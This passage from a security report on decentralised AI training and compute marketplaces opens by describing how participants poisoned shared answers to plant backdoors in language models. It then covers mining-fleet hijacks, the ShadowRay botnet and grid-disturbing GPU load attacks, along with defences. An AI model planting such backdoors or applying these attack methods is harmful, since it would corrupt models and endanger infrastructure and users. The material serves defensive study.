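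In reinforcement learning, an attacker can poison the answers that participants share. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, had one of four participants share correct answers with unwanted additions. The scoring system rewarded the whole answer because the final result was right, so the honest participants' models learned the additions. Within about 40 rounds, nearly all their answers to maths problems began with an irrelevant phrase. Another attack taught the models that 2 + 2 = 5, with a success rate of about 90%. A third attack succeeded in more than half of cases, making the models write programs that loaded a software library chosen by the attacker.

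Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One rejected answers containing words that the shared model was very unlikely to produce, and the other used a larger model to judge each answer. Both stopped the irrelevant phrase and the software library. The word check missed the false arithmetic, and the larger model stopped it only after about 50 rounds. Neither defence stopped an attack that made answers needlessly long. The larger model also rejected about a quarter of good honest answers.

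The models in these three studies had between one and eight billion parameters. It isn't clear how well the attacks would work on a much larger model with many more participants. The results do show that good performance on the intended task isn't evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### How Covenant-72B chose its contributors

Covenant-72B is a useful real case because its training run was large and open to strangers. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and participants generally needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 datacentre GPUs. At least 70 identities contributed during the run, though some may have shared an owner.

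Anyone with suitable hardware could submit updates, but a validator, which here means a participant that scores the others, decided which ones counted:

1. It ran quick checks on all participants, for instance that their copies of the model were up to date.
2. It tested some of the updates by applying them to the model and measuring the fall in loss on a small sample of text.
3. It compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A bigger improvement on the other data suggested that the participant had copied somebody else's work, and lowered its score.
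4. It combined these results with past performance, chose at most 20 participants for the round and published the list.
5. Everyone downloaded the chosen updates, adjusted them for unusual size relative to the median, and took a plain average.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator selected 16.9 of those updates for the model. The size adjustment would have stopped the attacker who sent −59, but the score does not test for a hidden trigger, so an update could reduce the loss on ordinary text and still carry a backdoor.

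Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the scoring system in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They acknowledge that it may fail to detect some malicious behaviour and that a bad update may get through before the sender's score falls.

An attacker would need 11 successful identities to fill a majority of the 20 places, which means 88 B200s at the minimum of eight per identity. That is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a cloud company. The attacker would also have to keep submitting useful work to hold those places, but might be able to do so while slowly inserting a backdoor.

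The validator could influence the result more easily by leaving participants off the list. In the earlier run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator with the most stake published the list and supplied copies of the model to newcomers. Someone could therefore have gained this power by acquiring the most stake, without contributing any GPUs. The Covenant-72B report refers only to "the validator".

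### Who controls the run

Covenant AI's team also changed the training settings during the run, first when participation was lower than planned and later when progress slowed. After the joint training ended, the team trained the chat version separately on another 14.8 billion tokens, which gave it final control over how that version behaves, regardless of what participants had contributed. Bittensor's root key, which Covenant AI and the network later disputed, was another source of control over payments.

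The operator of a newer run kept more of the work for itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over 40 days with 330 contributors' machines. Most contributors used consumer GPUs, so joining was much cheaper than joining the Covenant-72B run. But a single service called the Authorizer admitted participants, checked their software and assigned them to a part of the model.

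Contributors could hold only the middle stages of the model. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, and only its machines averaged the copies of each stage. This kept unreliable contributors from interrupting the averaging, but it also let Pluralis alter the result or end the run. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", although they aim to remove the central coordinator.

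Other projects have controlled admission more directly. According to Lidin and colleagues, only approved participants could help train Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes central screening for the test network, with open entry planned for later. Until then, whoever screens participants can also exclude honest ones.

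*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of centralisation. In one, a single server combines the updates. In the other, an organisation tells the machines what to do and manages their resources. Even if participants replaced the server by correctly calculating the median of their updates among themselves, one company could still decide what data to use, who takes part and when training stops.

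A participant who plants a backdoor can control some of the model's behaviour without any of these powers. An operator can have all of them and also influence the model's behaviour by choosing different data or selecting which updates count. Robust combination protects mainly against participants. An attacker who captures the operator's gatekeeping service can fill the run with its own machines, which then determine the median.

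Publishing a model during training makes it easier for participants to leave if someone captures the run. Covenant AI released intermediate copies under an open licence, so anyone with enough GPUs could continue training from one of them under a new coordinator. Pluralis is working towards models that no participant can extract in full. That would help contributors share in the model's commercial value, but make it much harder for them to take the model with them if they left a captured run.

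## Securing the software that controls many machines at once

Machines owned by hundreds of people can still depend on one program, so an intruder may be able to control them all by breaking into that program alone.

### The attack on Luxor's Commander

Large Bitcoin miners run thousands of machines across several sites, so they need software to monitor and configure them remotely. Luxor, a mining services company, sells a program called Commander for this. Hashrate Index's *Introducing Commander* explains that a small program on a computer at each site connects to Luxor's cloud, reports the machines' status and carries out remote commands across the whole fleet. Luxor advertised Commander partly as a way to avoid "vendor sprawl", meaning separate suppliers for services such as pools and fleet management. Using one supplier is convenient for the customer, but one break-in can then affect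 more of the business.

On 14 November 2026 someone exploited a flaw in Luxor's Commander software and changed the setting that determines which mining pool each machine works for. According to Radar Digital's *Attack on Luxor diverts Bitcoin mining rewards*, the machines kept running on their owners' electricity, but the rewards went to someone else through a pool called OCEAN. Luxor confirmed the breach the next day, saying that it affected just over a dozen customer accounts and that its engineers fixed the flaw in about two hours. It also said that nobody had taken data or compromised its own mining pool, and it promised to compensate customers in full.

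Early reports mentioned about 64,000 machines with a combined hash rate of 13 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 13 × 10¹⁸ guesses each second. Luxor hasn't confirmed either number, but they are consistent with each other, since they imply about 200 trillion guesses per second per machine, which is normal for a recent model. Bitcoin's total hash rate was roughly 1,000 EH/s, so the attacker would have held about 1.3% of it.

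At the price per machine in Schwab Asset Management's estimate, 64,000 new machines would cost about $187 million. That comparison flatters the attacker, though, because it had the machines for only a couple of hours. A fairer one is the value of the mining itself. In two hours Bitcoin produces about 12 blocks, so 13 EH/s would earn on average

12 × 3.125 × 1.3% ≈ 0.49 bitcoins,

or about $31,000 at the time. Renting the same hash rate for two hours would presumably have cost a bit more than that, if anyone had so much to rent. Breaking in therefore saves little for an attacker who wants 1% of Bitcoin for an afternoon. It saves far more for one who wants a share too big to rent, or who can stay inside for months.

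CoinDesk traced three payments, worth about 0.243 bitcoins or $15,700, to an address that a hosting company had linked to the attack. That total doesn't measure the customers' losses. OCEAN pays for work done over a rolling period, so the address could keep receiving money after the machines had stopped working for it. Nobody has established who controls the address. Luxor's chief executive, Nick Hansen, blamed a "sophisticated AI-enabled vector", but by 16 November the company hadn't published details that would let outsiders judge that claim.

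The attacker reportedly took about 13 EH/s from Luxor's customers, far short of a majority of Bitcoin's hash rate. A hijacker would need to take just over 500 EH/s, nearly 40 times as much. Someone buying new machines would need more than 1,000 EH/s, because buying leaves the honest miners' hash rate intact. To double spend, a hijacker would also have to direct the machines to a pool it controlled, since the attack requires mining a chain in secret. On a smaller chain that uses Bitcoin's hash function and has less than 13 EH/s of its own, one break-in of this size would be enough for a majority.

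### Impersonated mining pools

In the same month, an attacker redirected miners without breaking into any machine, pool or management program. Mining machines usually receive their work through a protocol called Stratum. Its first version, from 2012, sends everything unencrypted and gives a machine no way to check that it is connected to its pool. The attacker used false routing announcements to divert internet traffic meant for the pool, then posed as the pool.

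*SECURITY ALERT*, published on 25 November 2026 by Braiins, which runs a mining pool and makes software for miners, describes how the attack was discovered. Machines in Brazil lost their connection, reconnected to what looked like the same pool at the same address, and began receiving work at a difficulty no pool would set for a single machine. They ran at full speed while the real pool's dashboard showed them as idle. Braiins found no record of sending such work to anyone in the previous 30 days, so it looked for other machines that had disconnected and reconnected in the same seconds.

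| Dates in November | Region | Episodes | Size of each | Share of Bitcoin's hash rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 | Latin America, mostly Brazil and Argentina | 19 | 120–400 sites | 0.004–0.017% | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 | Brazil | 1 | 3 machines in the recorded traffic | Not given | 3 minutes |
| 20 | Mostly Europe | 4 | 1,050–1,600 sites | 0.06–0.19% | 6 to 49 minutes |

The largest episode diverted 1.9 EH/s. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* puts the diverted rewards below $17,000. This is plausible, because even if every episode in Latin America and Europe had been as big and as long as the worst one in its region, the rewards would have totalled about 0.3 bitcoins, or just under $20,000.

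The spread of the attack is more worrying than the money. On 20 November it hit more than a thousand sites on hundreds of networks within the same second. The sites didn't need a common owner or management program, because they all used the same unencrypted protocol. Braiins believes the vast majority of Bitcoin's hash rate still uses it, and says public routing data shows the same technique aimed at most of the large pools. The company offers the fixes it recommends, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger. But the weakness is real. Back in 2014, Dell SecureWorks described a thief who had diverted miners with false routes and made roughly $83,000 from their work.

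A flaw in a pool's own software could affect even more hash rate. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (b10c, 2024) describes a flaw, found in January 2024, that could have let a single message make ViaBTC, then the fourth-largest pool, waste 60 EH/s on an out-of-date block. The sender wouldn't have gained that hash rate, but wasting it would have increased every other miner's share of the useful total. A miner with 30% of all hash rate would have a majority of what was still working if it could idle other miners' machines that made up slightly more than 40% of the original total. ViaBTC fixed the flaw and paid the developer b10c a reward worth about $2,000.

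### ShadowRay 2.0

An intruder can do more with a GPU cluster than with a Bitcoin mining machine, including running software that steals the owner's data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report for the security company Oligo, describes a campaign of attacks on Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many computers.

Ray accepts jobs without checking who sent them. This is convenient on a private network, but it lets anyone run programs on a cluster that is reachable from the internet. The attackers submitted jobs as a legitimate user would, then used Ray's scheduler to put their software on every machine in the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a self-propagating botnet, because it spreads without someone directing each step.

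The software mostly mined Monero. It targeted clusters with NVIDIA GPUs, particularly A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. It limited itself to about 60% of the processors so that owners wouldn't notice. In one case it used 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. It also shut down miners that rival groups had installed.

The attackers sent updates to hijacked machines through an account on GitLab, a code-sharing site, which the machines checked for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025, and within days the attackers moved to GitHub, a similar site. After a second removal on 17 November, they were back the same day. The operation may have started as early as September 2024. If so, some intruders may have had control for over a year. That is much closer to capture than two hours inside Commander, although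 they held many separate clusters rather than one network.

Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when it reported the first such campaign in March 2024. Oligo had confirmed only a portion of them as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys that people set up to study attackers.

Ray's developers dispute that this is a vulnerability. They say that Ray isn't meant for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that users have to provide security from outside the cluster, so there is no fixed version to install. This is a defensible way to build an internal tool, and the developers did publish guidance after the first campaign, but many users ignored the warning. Compute marketplaces rent machines to strangers over the internet, and one that builds on Ray can't rely on it to keep those strangers apart.

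### What an intruder could do on a compute marketplace

Compute marketplaces need the same kinds of shared software as miners and AI companies. What an intruder gains depends on the component:

| Component | Normal use | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | Configures and restarts machines remotely | Redirect providers' earnings, move machines to another network, or switch them off together |
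| Scheduler | Decides which machine runs each job | Send a chosen customer's jobs to machines it controls, or run its own program everywhere |
| Update channel | Delivers new software to providers | Replace the software on every machine that accepts the update |
| Unencrypted connection | Carries jobs and results | Read prompts, change answers, or pose as the network |
| Key service | Unlocks encrypted machines once they pass a check | Unlock customers' data, or lock out honest providers |

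The update channel is usually the most dangerous, because an intruder can use it to replace the others. The fake software package behind the 2024 Bittensor theft shows how much damage one bad download can do.

Hijacking also bypasses many of the defences that work against a dishonest provider, because the intruder risks the machine owner's deposit, pending earnings and reputation instead of its own. Lin and Zhang's design audits established providers with good records less often, so they would make especially useful victims. If auditors caught false answers from a hijacked machine, the network would punish the owner and the intruder could move on to another machine.

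Ownership checks don't help much when an attacker hijacks GPUs through shared software, since the machines still belong to separate people with separate company records and addresses. A customer who sends one question to three independent owners could get the same false answer from all of them if they use the same compromised software. An assessor therefore has to find out which programs the providers share, as well as who owns their machines.

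The validators who keep the ledger share software too. If they all run the same program, a flaw in it could let an intruder control more than two-thirds of the voting weight without buying any tokens.

### Authentication and encryption

The simplest defence is for a cluster to accept jobs only from people who can prove who they are, and to keep its control panel off the open internet. This would have stopped most of ShadowRay 2.0.

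Miners can protect themselves with an encrypted connection that also proves the pool's identity. Braiins' *Data Privacy and Security for Bitcoin Miners* explains that the newer Stratum V2 protocol has this built in. Without this protection, a dishonest employee at a miner's internet provider, or in some cases a neighbour, could steal hash rate. Miners can also wrap the old protocol in TLS, the encryption that websites use, but this works only if the machine checks the pool's certificate. Otherwise it may set up an encrypted connection to an impostor. Machines too old for either option can connect through a small proxy on the owner's network. Backup connections need the same protection, since an attacker may be able to force a machine to use them.

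Internet providers could help by rejecting false routes. After a similar hijacking, the Internet Society (2014) noted that route validation would have blocked the attack, but that encryption was easier because only the two ends of the connection have to adopt it. With encryption, the attacker could have interrupted the miners' work but not stolen it. Encryption would be a big improvement for a marketplace too, though a customer with an urgent job could still lose time.

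Encryption wouldn't have prevented the attack on Commander, because the false settings came through Luxor's genuine service. To stop such an attack, each machine would need separate proof that its owner had approved the change, such as a signature from a key Luxor didn't hold.

### Signed and staggered updates

Providers should install only updates that carry the developer's digital signature. The signature shows that nobody altered the software after it was signed, but the software may still be unsafe, because an intruder who steals the signing key can sign anything. Requiring signatures from two organisations makes such an attack harder, provided that both check the code.

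Releasing updates in stages limits the damage if a bad one gets through. A network of 1,000 machines might send a new version to 10 on the first day, 100 on the second and the rest on the third. If someone notices a problem within a day, it affects 10 machines instead of 1,000. The first group should include machines with different owners and kinds of hardware. Malicious code could still stay inactive until every machine has it.

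Caution about updates can also delay fixes for flaws. Braiins notes in its security policy that mining fleets upgrade slowly, so a detailed warning on the first day can help attackers target those who haven't upgraded. It sometimes delays the warning for that reason. A network could have a faster route for urgent fixes, but an intruder would label a malicious update as urgent, so it would make sense to require more signatures for the fast route than for the slow one.

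### Several independent programs

A network can also encourage providers to use different management programs, ideally written by different teams. Suppose four programs each run on a quarter of the machines, and an intruder finds a flaw in one. If a customer has copies of a website on eight random machines, the chance that the intruder can take down all eight is

(1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536.

If every machine ran the same program, the intruder would be certain to succeed. Running different programs does much less to protect a confidential document held on all eight machines, because the intruder still has a 90% chance of reaching at least one copy.

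Four programs also have more flaws between them than one. If each has a 10% chance per year of a serious flaw that attackers find first, the chance of at least one such flaw rises from 10% to 34%. The chance of all four having one in the same year is 1 in 10,000 if the flaws are independent, but they often won't be, because developers reuse the same libraries and protocols. For example, using different mining software wouldn't have protected anyone from the impersonated pools if all of it used unencrypted Stratum.

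A sensible target is to keep every validator program below a third of the voting weight, so that a flaw in one can't halt the chain. That requires at least four programs, and small networks may struggle to pay even one good development team.

### Limits that a remote command can't override

The owner of a machine can also decide in advance what no remote command may do. Several limits would be useful on a marketplace:

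- The machine pays only to addresses that the owner has approved with a separate key.
- It connects only to networks on a list that the owner keeps locally.
- Important changes take effect after a delay, and the owner gets a warning through another channel.
- One command can affect only a small fraction of a fleet at a time.
- The owner can disconnect the machine without going through the management service.

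Luxor needed about two hours to fix Commander. A three-hour delay on any change of mining pool would probably have prevented the diversion, as long as the attacker couldn't shorten the delay. If the delay is a setting in the same cloud service, an intruder can change it, so it has to sit on the machine or at the site, in software that remote updates can't replace.

Owners also need a way to detect intruders without relying on the compromised program. Ray's dashboard showed GPUs as idle while they were mining, but an electricity meter would have shown them using power. Comparing meter readings with the jobs customers are paying for would catch a fairly crude intruder, and perhaps a careful one whose low use continued long enough to show up on the bill.

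These limits make remote management less useful. Miners buy programs like Commander partly to adjust their machines automatically as prices change, and a three-hour delay on every setting would make those adjustments late. The limits should therefore be strict for payment addresses, mining pools and software updates, which rarely need to change quickly, and looser for routine adjustments. Someone with three GPUs at home can approve each important change in person, but a company with 60,000 machines will want to approve them in bulk, and it should keep the key for this away from the management service.

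## Whether rented or captured compute could disturb the power grid

A GPU draws much more electricity when working than when idle, so whoever controls its jobs also controls part of its power demand. In a load-altering attack, someone disturbs a power grid by coordinating large changes in demand. Earlier research mostly assumed that the attacker would have to hijack a huge number of household devices, such as air conditioners, but an attacker could instead rent GPUs through a compute marketplace.

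Grid operators have to match generation to demand from second to second. If demand suddenly drops, the generators receive more power than they deliver, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises. Let S be the generators' total capacity, f₀ the normal frequency, and H their inertia constant, which measures in seconds how much energy their spinning parts store. A sudden loss of P megawatts of demand initially raises the frequency at a rate of

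P × f₀ / (2 × H × S).

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 60 Hz grid with about 30,000 megawatts (MW) of generators and an inertia constant (H) of four seconds. After a loss of 1,976 MW, the grid's frequency changed by 0.46 Hz per second in the simulation, compared with 0.49 from the formula. Switching off 1 MW would change the frequency about one two-thousandth as fast.

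Switching a load on or off once therefore disturbs the grid only if the load is enormous. Repeated switching may do so with a smaller load, because a grid has natural frequencies at which it oscillates, and the effects of small, well-timed changes can build up like pushes on a playground swing.

### Why independent jobs cancel out

AI training often alternates between calculation, when GPUs draw a lot of power, and communication, when they draw less. Suppose each of N GPUs spends half of its time 100 watts above its average demand and the other half 100 watts below. If they all switch together, the total deviates from its average by 100 × N watts. If their timings are independent, one GPU's high phase often coincides with another's low phase. The squares of the deviations then add up instead of the deviations themselves, so the total typically deviates by

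√(N × 100²) = 100 × √N watts.

With 10,000 GPUs, that is 10 kilowatts, compared with 1,000 kilowatts (1 MW) if they switch together.

The cancellation depends on the number of independent jobs rather than GPUs, because the GPUs in one large training job usually work in step. If the same 10,000 GPUs ran a hundred jobs of equal size, the typical deviation would be 100 kilowatts.

Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, modelled this for a data centre that rents machines to many customers. They kept the average demand the same and changed only how the training work was divided:

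| Training jobs in the data centre | Swing from highest to lowest demand, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| One job, or many jobs that an attacker has fully synchronised | 58% |
| Three large jobs with 40% of the demand, plus many small ones | 29% |
| Many jobs with well-mixed timings | 12% |

The 29% case involves no attacker. The three large jobs run at slightly different speeds, so they drift in and out of step and the swing keeps recurring. Jobs that run at exactly the same speed never drift apart, so whether they cancel out or add up depends on when they start. A data centre can therefore produce a large oscillation by accident, which makes a deliberate one harder to recognise.

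### Bit2Watt

In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) tested whether an ordinary customer could make a GPU's power demand change very quickly without special access to the machine. They measured six NVIDIA models in their laboratory, using a purpose-built program and a modified training job. The swings ranged from 103 watts on an RTX 2080 to 355 watts on an RTX 4090. A datacentre GPU, the A100, swung by 135 watts with the purpose-built program and 215 watts with the training job. This is good evidence that a customer's software can control the power demand of a single card.

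The result that attracts attention comes from a simulation of a small local power system with 1 MW of total demand. In the headline case, solar panels and other distributed energy resources supply 90% of its power. These sources connect through inverters, which are electronic converters without the heavy spinning parts that steady an ordinary generator. With 1,000 GPUs switching in perfect step:

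- Unwanted components of the current reached 46.8% of the size of the main one, while the guideline that Ji and colleagues cite allows 13%.
- The damping ratio fell to −0.27. A positive ratio means that a disturbance dies away, and a negative one means that it grows.

The second result depends heavily on the share of inverter-based power. The distortion was still 19.6% when that share was 10% instead of 90%, but the system became unstable only when the share was high and there were many GPUs, starting at roughly 800 GPUs with an 80% share.

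The simulation by Ji and colleagues is a worst case, with 1,000 identical, perfectly timed GPUs making up about a quarter of the system's demand. GPUs could reach that share on a campus with its own solar panels, but not on a national grid. The simulated load also looks too strong. Their formula makes it range from −150 to 250 kilowatts, but the negative values are impossible because GPUs can't send power back to the grid. The range is also equivalent to 400 watts per card, about twice the 204 watts they measured with the purpose-built program on the RTX 3090, the model they were simulating. Unless the formula contains a misprint, the simulation overstates the attack.

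Alexakis and colleagues object more broadly that a data centre's own power electronics absorb much of such fast variation before it reaches the wider grid. Ji and colleagues' bench tests on an 8-kilowatt system with six GPUs partly support this. The servers' power supplies removed much of the fastest variation, but the backup power unit turned some of the disturbance into slower distortion and passed it on.

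*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, in which an attacker sent an AI service requests that used unusually large amounts of computing. The extra demand alone didn't destabilise the small power system. The attacker also had to tamper with the solar inverters' settings, which requires breaking into the power equipment.

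### Rented Oscillations

Alexakis and colleagues propose an attack that uses slower swings in power demand, which pass through a data centre's electronics. The attacker rents many GPUs in one region and runs synchronised, deliberately inefficient training jobs on them. Each job looks like the work of a customer who hasn't optimised their code. In a laboratory test on one GPU, a well-optimised training job drew nearly constant power, while an inefficient one alternated between high and low demand.

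They also ran an authorised test on one of the world's twenty fastest supercomputers. Its GPUs weren't available yet, so they used ordinary processors and made several machines raise and lower their power demand together. The voltage at a laboratory about a kilometre away, connected to the same substation, began to oscillate by 0.2 volts from peak to trough. If the supply was nominally 230 volts, that is less than 0.1%.

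The effect was small partly because they controlled only a small share of the machine, which also reportedly has batteries and flywheels to smooth its demand. The test is good evidence that coordinated computing can have a measurable effect outside the building, but it falls far short of showing that such computing can cause damage.

The evidence for larger effects again comes from simulation. Alexakis and colleagues added a 420-MW data centre to a standard test model of a grid and simulated swings in its power demand. Generators have automatic controls that steady the voltage and damp oscillations, but each control has a limit. For one simulated generator, swings of about 5 MW pushed one control to its limit, and swings of about 70 MW pushed another control to its limit. Once the controls reached their limits, the oscillation grew much larger than a simpler model predicted.

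Even so, the simulated grid didn't collapse and the oscillation stayed within bounds, although a real oscillation of that type might force a generator to reduce its output or disconnect. These results suggest that repeated swings of a few tens of megawatts could cause trouble at a vulnerable location, whereas a single loss of that size would have little effect on a grid.

### What accidents show about the grid

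Data centres have already disturbed grids by accident, on a much larger scale than either experiment:

| Date | Region | Demand that disappeared | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | West Texas | More than 1,500 MW | A grid fault affected about 400 facilities, including oil and gas sites |
| July 2024 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW | Data centres switched to backup power after a line fault |
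| February 2025 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW | A similar event |
| July 2026 | Virginia | About 3,800 MW | Data centres switched to backup power after a line fault |

The 2026 event is the best documented. PJM, which operates the largest grid in the United States, traced it to a mechanical failure that took one transmission line out of service on the morning of 22 July. Data centres reacted to the brief disturbance by switching to their own backup power. The first wave removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect.

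McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors from Washington to Chicago picked up the voltage disturbance. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows thirty. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's Operating Committee, Wharton (2026) says the data centres probably disconnected because of poor "ride-through", the ability of equipment to stay connected during a short change in voltage. The committee's chair argued that they shouldn't have disconnected, because the grid had cleared the fault normally.

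The accident suggests that a large grid can absorb a sizeable shock, since PJM lost about 3.8% of its load without a cascade of failures. In one of Ji and colleagues' simulations, a disturbance affecting 2% of the load on a large transmission network led the network to lose 81% of its load. PJM's experience is a reason to treat that simulated blackout with caution, although the comparison isn't exact because neighbouring grids helped PJM. The simulation also started with the 2% disturbance already under way, so it isn't evidence that rented GPUs could cause one.

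In the accident, however, the data centres' protective settings turned the loss of one line into a loss of thousands of megawatts. A deliberate disturbance could in principle set off the same reaction. Nobody has demonstrated this with rented compute, and a transmission line fault is a far bigger shock than the 0.2-volt oscillation in the supercomputer test.

Oscillations have happened by accident too. Mughees and colleagues describe a nearly two-hour oscillation in Virginia that investigators traced to a single data-centre campus. The cause appears to have been an interaction between the campus's power electronics and the grid, not the timing of its computing jobs. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, has also recorded large drops and significant oscillations that developed within seconds. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action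 Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), this leaves operators little or no time to respond.

### How many GPUs a swing would need

The number of GPUs an attacker would need is the size of the power swing divided by the change in demand per GPU. With the cards that Ji and colleagues measured, a 1 MW swing would take between about 2,800 and 9,700 GPUs, all changing their demand at the same time. At a mid-range 200 watts per card, it would take 5,000.

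Newer datacentre hardware draws much more power. According to Mughees and colleagues, one of NVIDIA's latest racks, which holds 72 GPUs, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. If the rack's demand could fall to a quarter of its peak, the swing would be at least 2 kilowatts per GPU, and 500 GPUs would be enough for a 1 MW swing.

| Swing | GPUs needed at 200 watts each | GPUs needed at 2,000 watts each |
|---|---|---|
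| 1 MW | 5,000 | 500 |
| 70 MW, the larger of the two control limits in the test model | 350,000 | 35,000 |
| 1,500 MW, as in the 2024 accident | 7.5 million | 750,000 |
| 3,800 MW, as in the 2026 accident | 19 million | 1.9 million |

Akash had 217 available GPUs in May 2026. A customer who rented all of them could swing power demand by about 0.04 MW at 200 watts per GPU, or about 0.4 MW even at 2,000 watts. That might matter to a single building, but not to a regional grid.

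io.net's claim of more than 300,000 verified GPUs would be a different matter. At 200 watts each, they add up to 60 MW, but only if they are all real, free to rent and on the same grid. Spread evenly over the 138 countries that io.net draws on, they would produce about 0.4 MW per country. The real distribution is certainly uneven, so suppose instead that a tenth of them share one grid. They could then produce 6 MW, which is above the smaller of the two control limits in the test model. But the roughly 12,000 usable GPUs that io.net counted after its 2024 Sybil attack would give only 2.4 MW worldwide.

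Some decentralised work is synchronised by design. For example, the machines that trained Covenant-72B all paused at the same time to exchange updates. An average round involved about 195 GPUs, assuming each participant used the minimum of eight. If every GPU's demand fell by a full kilowatt during the pause, total demand would drop by about 0.2 MW worldwide.

On these figures, today's GPU marketplaces are too small to threaten a large grid directly. A small local grid that relies heavily on inverters is more exposed, but the attacker would have to find enough rentable GPUs on it. Large conventional data centres and Bitcoin mines are a much bigger concern. An intruder reportedly reached 64,000 mining machines through Luxor's Commander. At about 3 kW each, they would draw roughly 200 MW, though probably not all from one grid.

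The estimate for marketplaces could soon be outdated. If a network attracted 35,000 of the newest GPUs to one region, a single party controlling them could produce a 70-MW swing in power demand. Money might not be much of an obstacle, because each GPU rents for $0.39 to $2.99 per hour, according to Ji and colleagues, and the attacker would pay only for the hours it used.

### Why distance helps only between separate grids

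A swing in power demand in Brazil doesn't add to one in Germany, because the two countries are on separate grids. If 10,000 GPUs each change their demand by 200 watts at the same time, the swing is 2 MW on a single grid, but only 0.1 MW per grid if the GPUs are spread evenly over twenty unconnected grids. An attacker therefore gains little by synchronising machines on different continents, even though computer clocks make this easy.

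Putting the same GPUs in twenty cities on one grid gives much weaker protection. The swing at each local substation is smaller, but the grid as a whole still has to absorb all 2 MW. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated AI data centres on models of two North American grids. They found that both enlarging single sites and dispersing sites within a grid could strengthen oscillations, the latter because machines in different places can excite different natural frequencies. The study modelled ordinary AI work rather than attacks, but the electrical effect is the same.

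A marketplace's GPUs may also be more concentrated than a list of countries suggests. Providers have an incentive to set up where electricity is cheap. Alexakis and colleagues also note that rental platforms let customers choose machines in one region, which a customer may do for a good reason, such as faster connections between the machines.

Some defences against other kinds of capture could make the clustering worse. For instance, a network that admits only machines in recognised datacentres concentrates its power demand in places that already have many datacentres.

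### Finding the jobs responsible

A data centre can look for jobs whose demand rises and falls with everyone else's. Let p be the amount by which one job's demand is above its average at a given moment, and q the same for all other jobs combined. Alexakis and colleagues measure the size of the total fluctuation by squaring it and adding up the result over time. Removing the job changes each squared value from (p + q)² to q², so the job's contribution is the sum over time of

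p² + 2pq.

The second term is positive if the job tends to rise and fall with the others, and negative if it tends to offset them. In a simulated facility with 5,040 computing nodes, this method ranked all 3,455 nodes in the three largest jobs ahead of every other node. The method identifies the jobs that contribute most to an oscillation, but it can't show whether anyone intended the oscillation.

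Fast switching of the Bit2Watt type is harder to detect because ordinary monitoring tools record averages, which smooth it out. Ji and colleagues found that dedicated electrical sensors detected it much more reliably than the usual cloud monitoring.

The same method would also be harder to use in a marketplace, because its machines may sit behind hundreds of electricity meters, whereas a data centre has its own. The network would have to collect timed power readings from every provider on a grid, and a dishonest provider could falsify them.

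### Retiming jobs

An operator can also cancel out an oscillation without identifying who caused it. If two equal jobs alternate between high and low demand at the same speed, delaying one until it is half a cycle behind the other makes its demand high when the other's is low. Alexakis and colleagues first slow the jobs to a common speed, or a multiple of it, then calculate the best delay for each.

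In a simulation with 100 synchronised jobs, the method reduced the typical oscillation from 30.7 to 4.6 MW. With three large unsynchronised jobs, the reduction was smaller, from 26.6 to 17.3 MW, because the power swings of three jobs can't cancel out as fully as those of a hundred. In a test on 20 real computers, with the measured demand scaled up to represent a 1,000-MW data centre, the oscillation fell from 199 to 31 MW.

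The jobs take longer as a result, though not necessarily by much. When Alexakis and colleagues coordinated two simulated data centres in different cities, the centres kept 96.8% of their throughput. Retiming helps less if jobs keep changing speed, but with variations of 10% it still removed 40–50% of the oscillation's energy.

Retiming jobs on a decentralised network requires a scheduler that can pause them on many owners' machines. Anyone who captured that scheduler could use the same commands to synchronise the jobs. When owners set limits to protect against hijacked management software, they should therefore also limit how often and how sharply a machine's power demand may change.

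### Storage, customer limits and grid rules

Batteries and supercapacitors can steady demand on the grid by supplying power during peaks and recharging during troughs. Mughees and colleagues recommend choosing equipment that responds at a speed similar to each disturbance, with backup power units handling the fastest changes and a large central battery handling the longer ones. They also describe backup units that stay connected through a voltage dip and then restore demand gradually, which addresses the problem behind the 2026 accident. A datacentre can spread the cost of this equipment over thousands of GPUs, but someone renting out one gaming card probably can't justify it.

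Rental companies can limit how much of a facility one customer may use. If the limit is 5%, an attacker needs at least twenty accounts to control the whole facility, so the limit works only if the company checks customers' identities. On a marketplace, the limit should apply to a customer's total across all machines on the same grid, since a customer could otherwise stay below it at every provider and still control a large total. Alexakis and colleagues also propose that customers declare training jobs in advance. The operator could then compare each machine's power use with the declared job.

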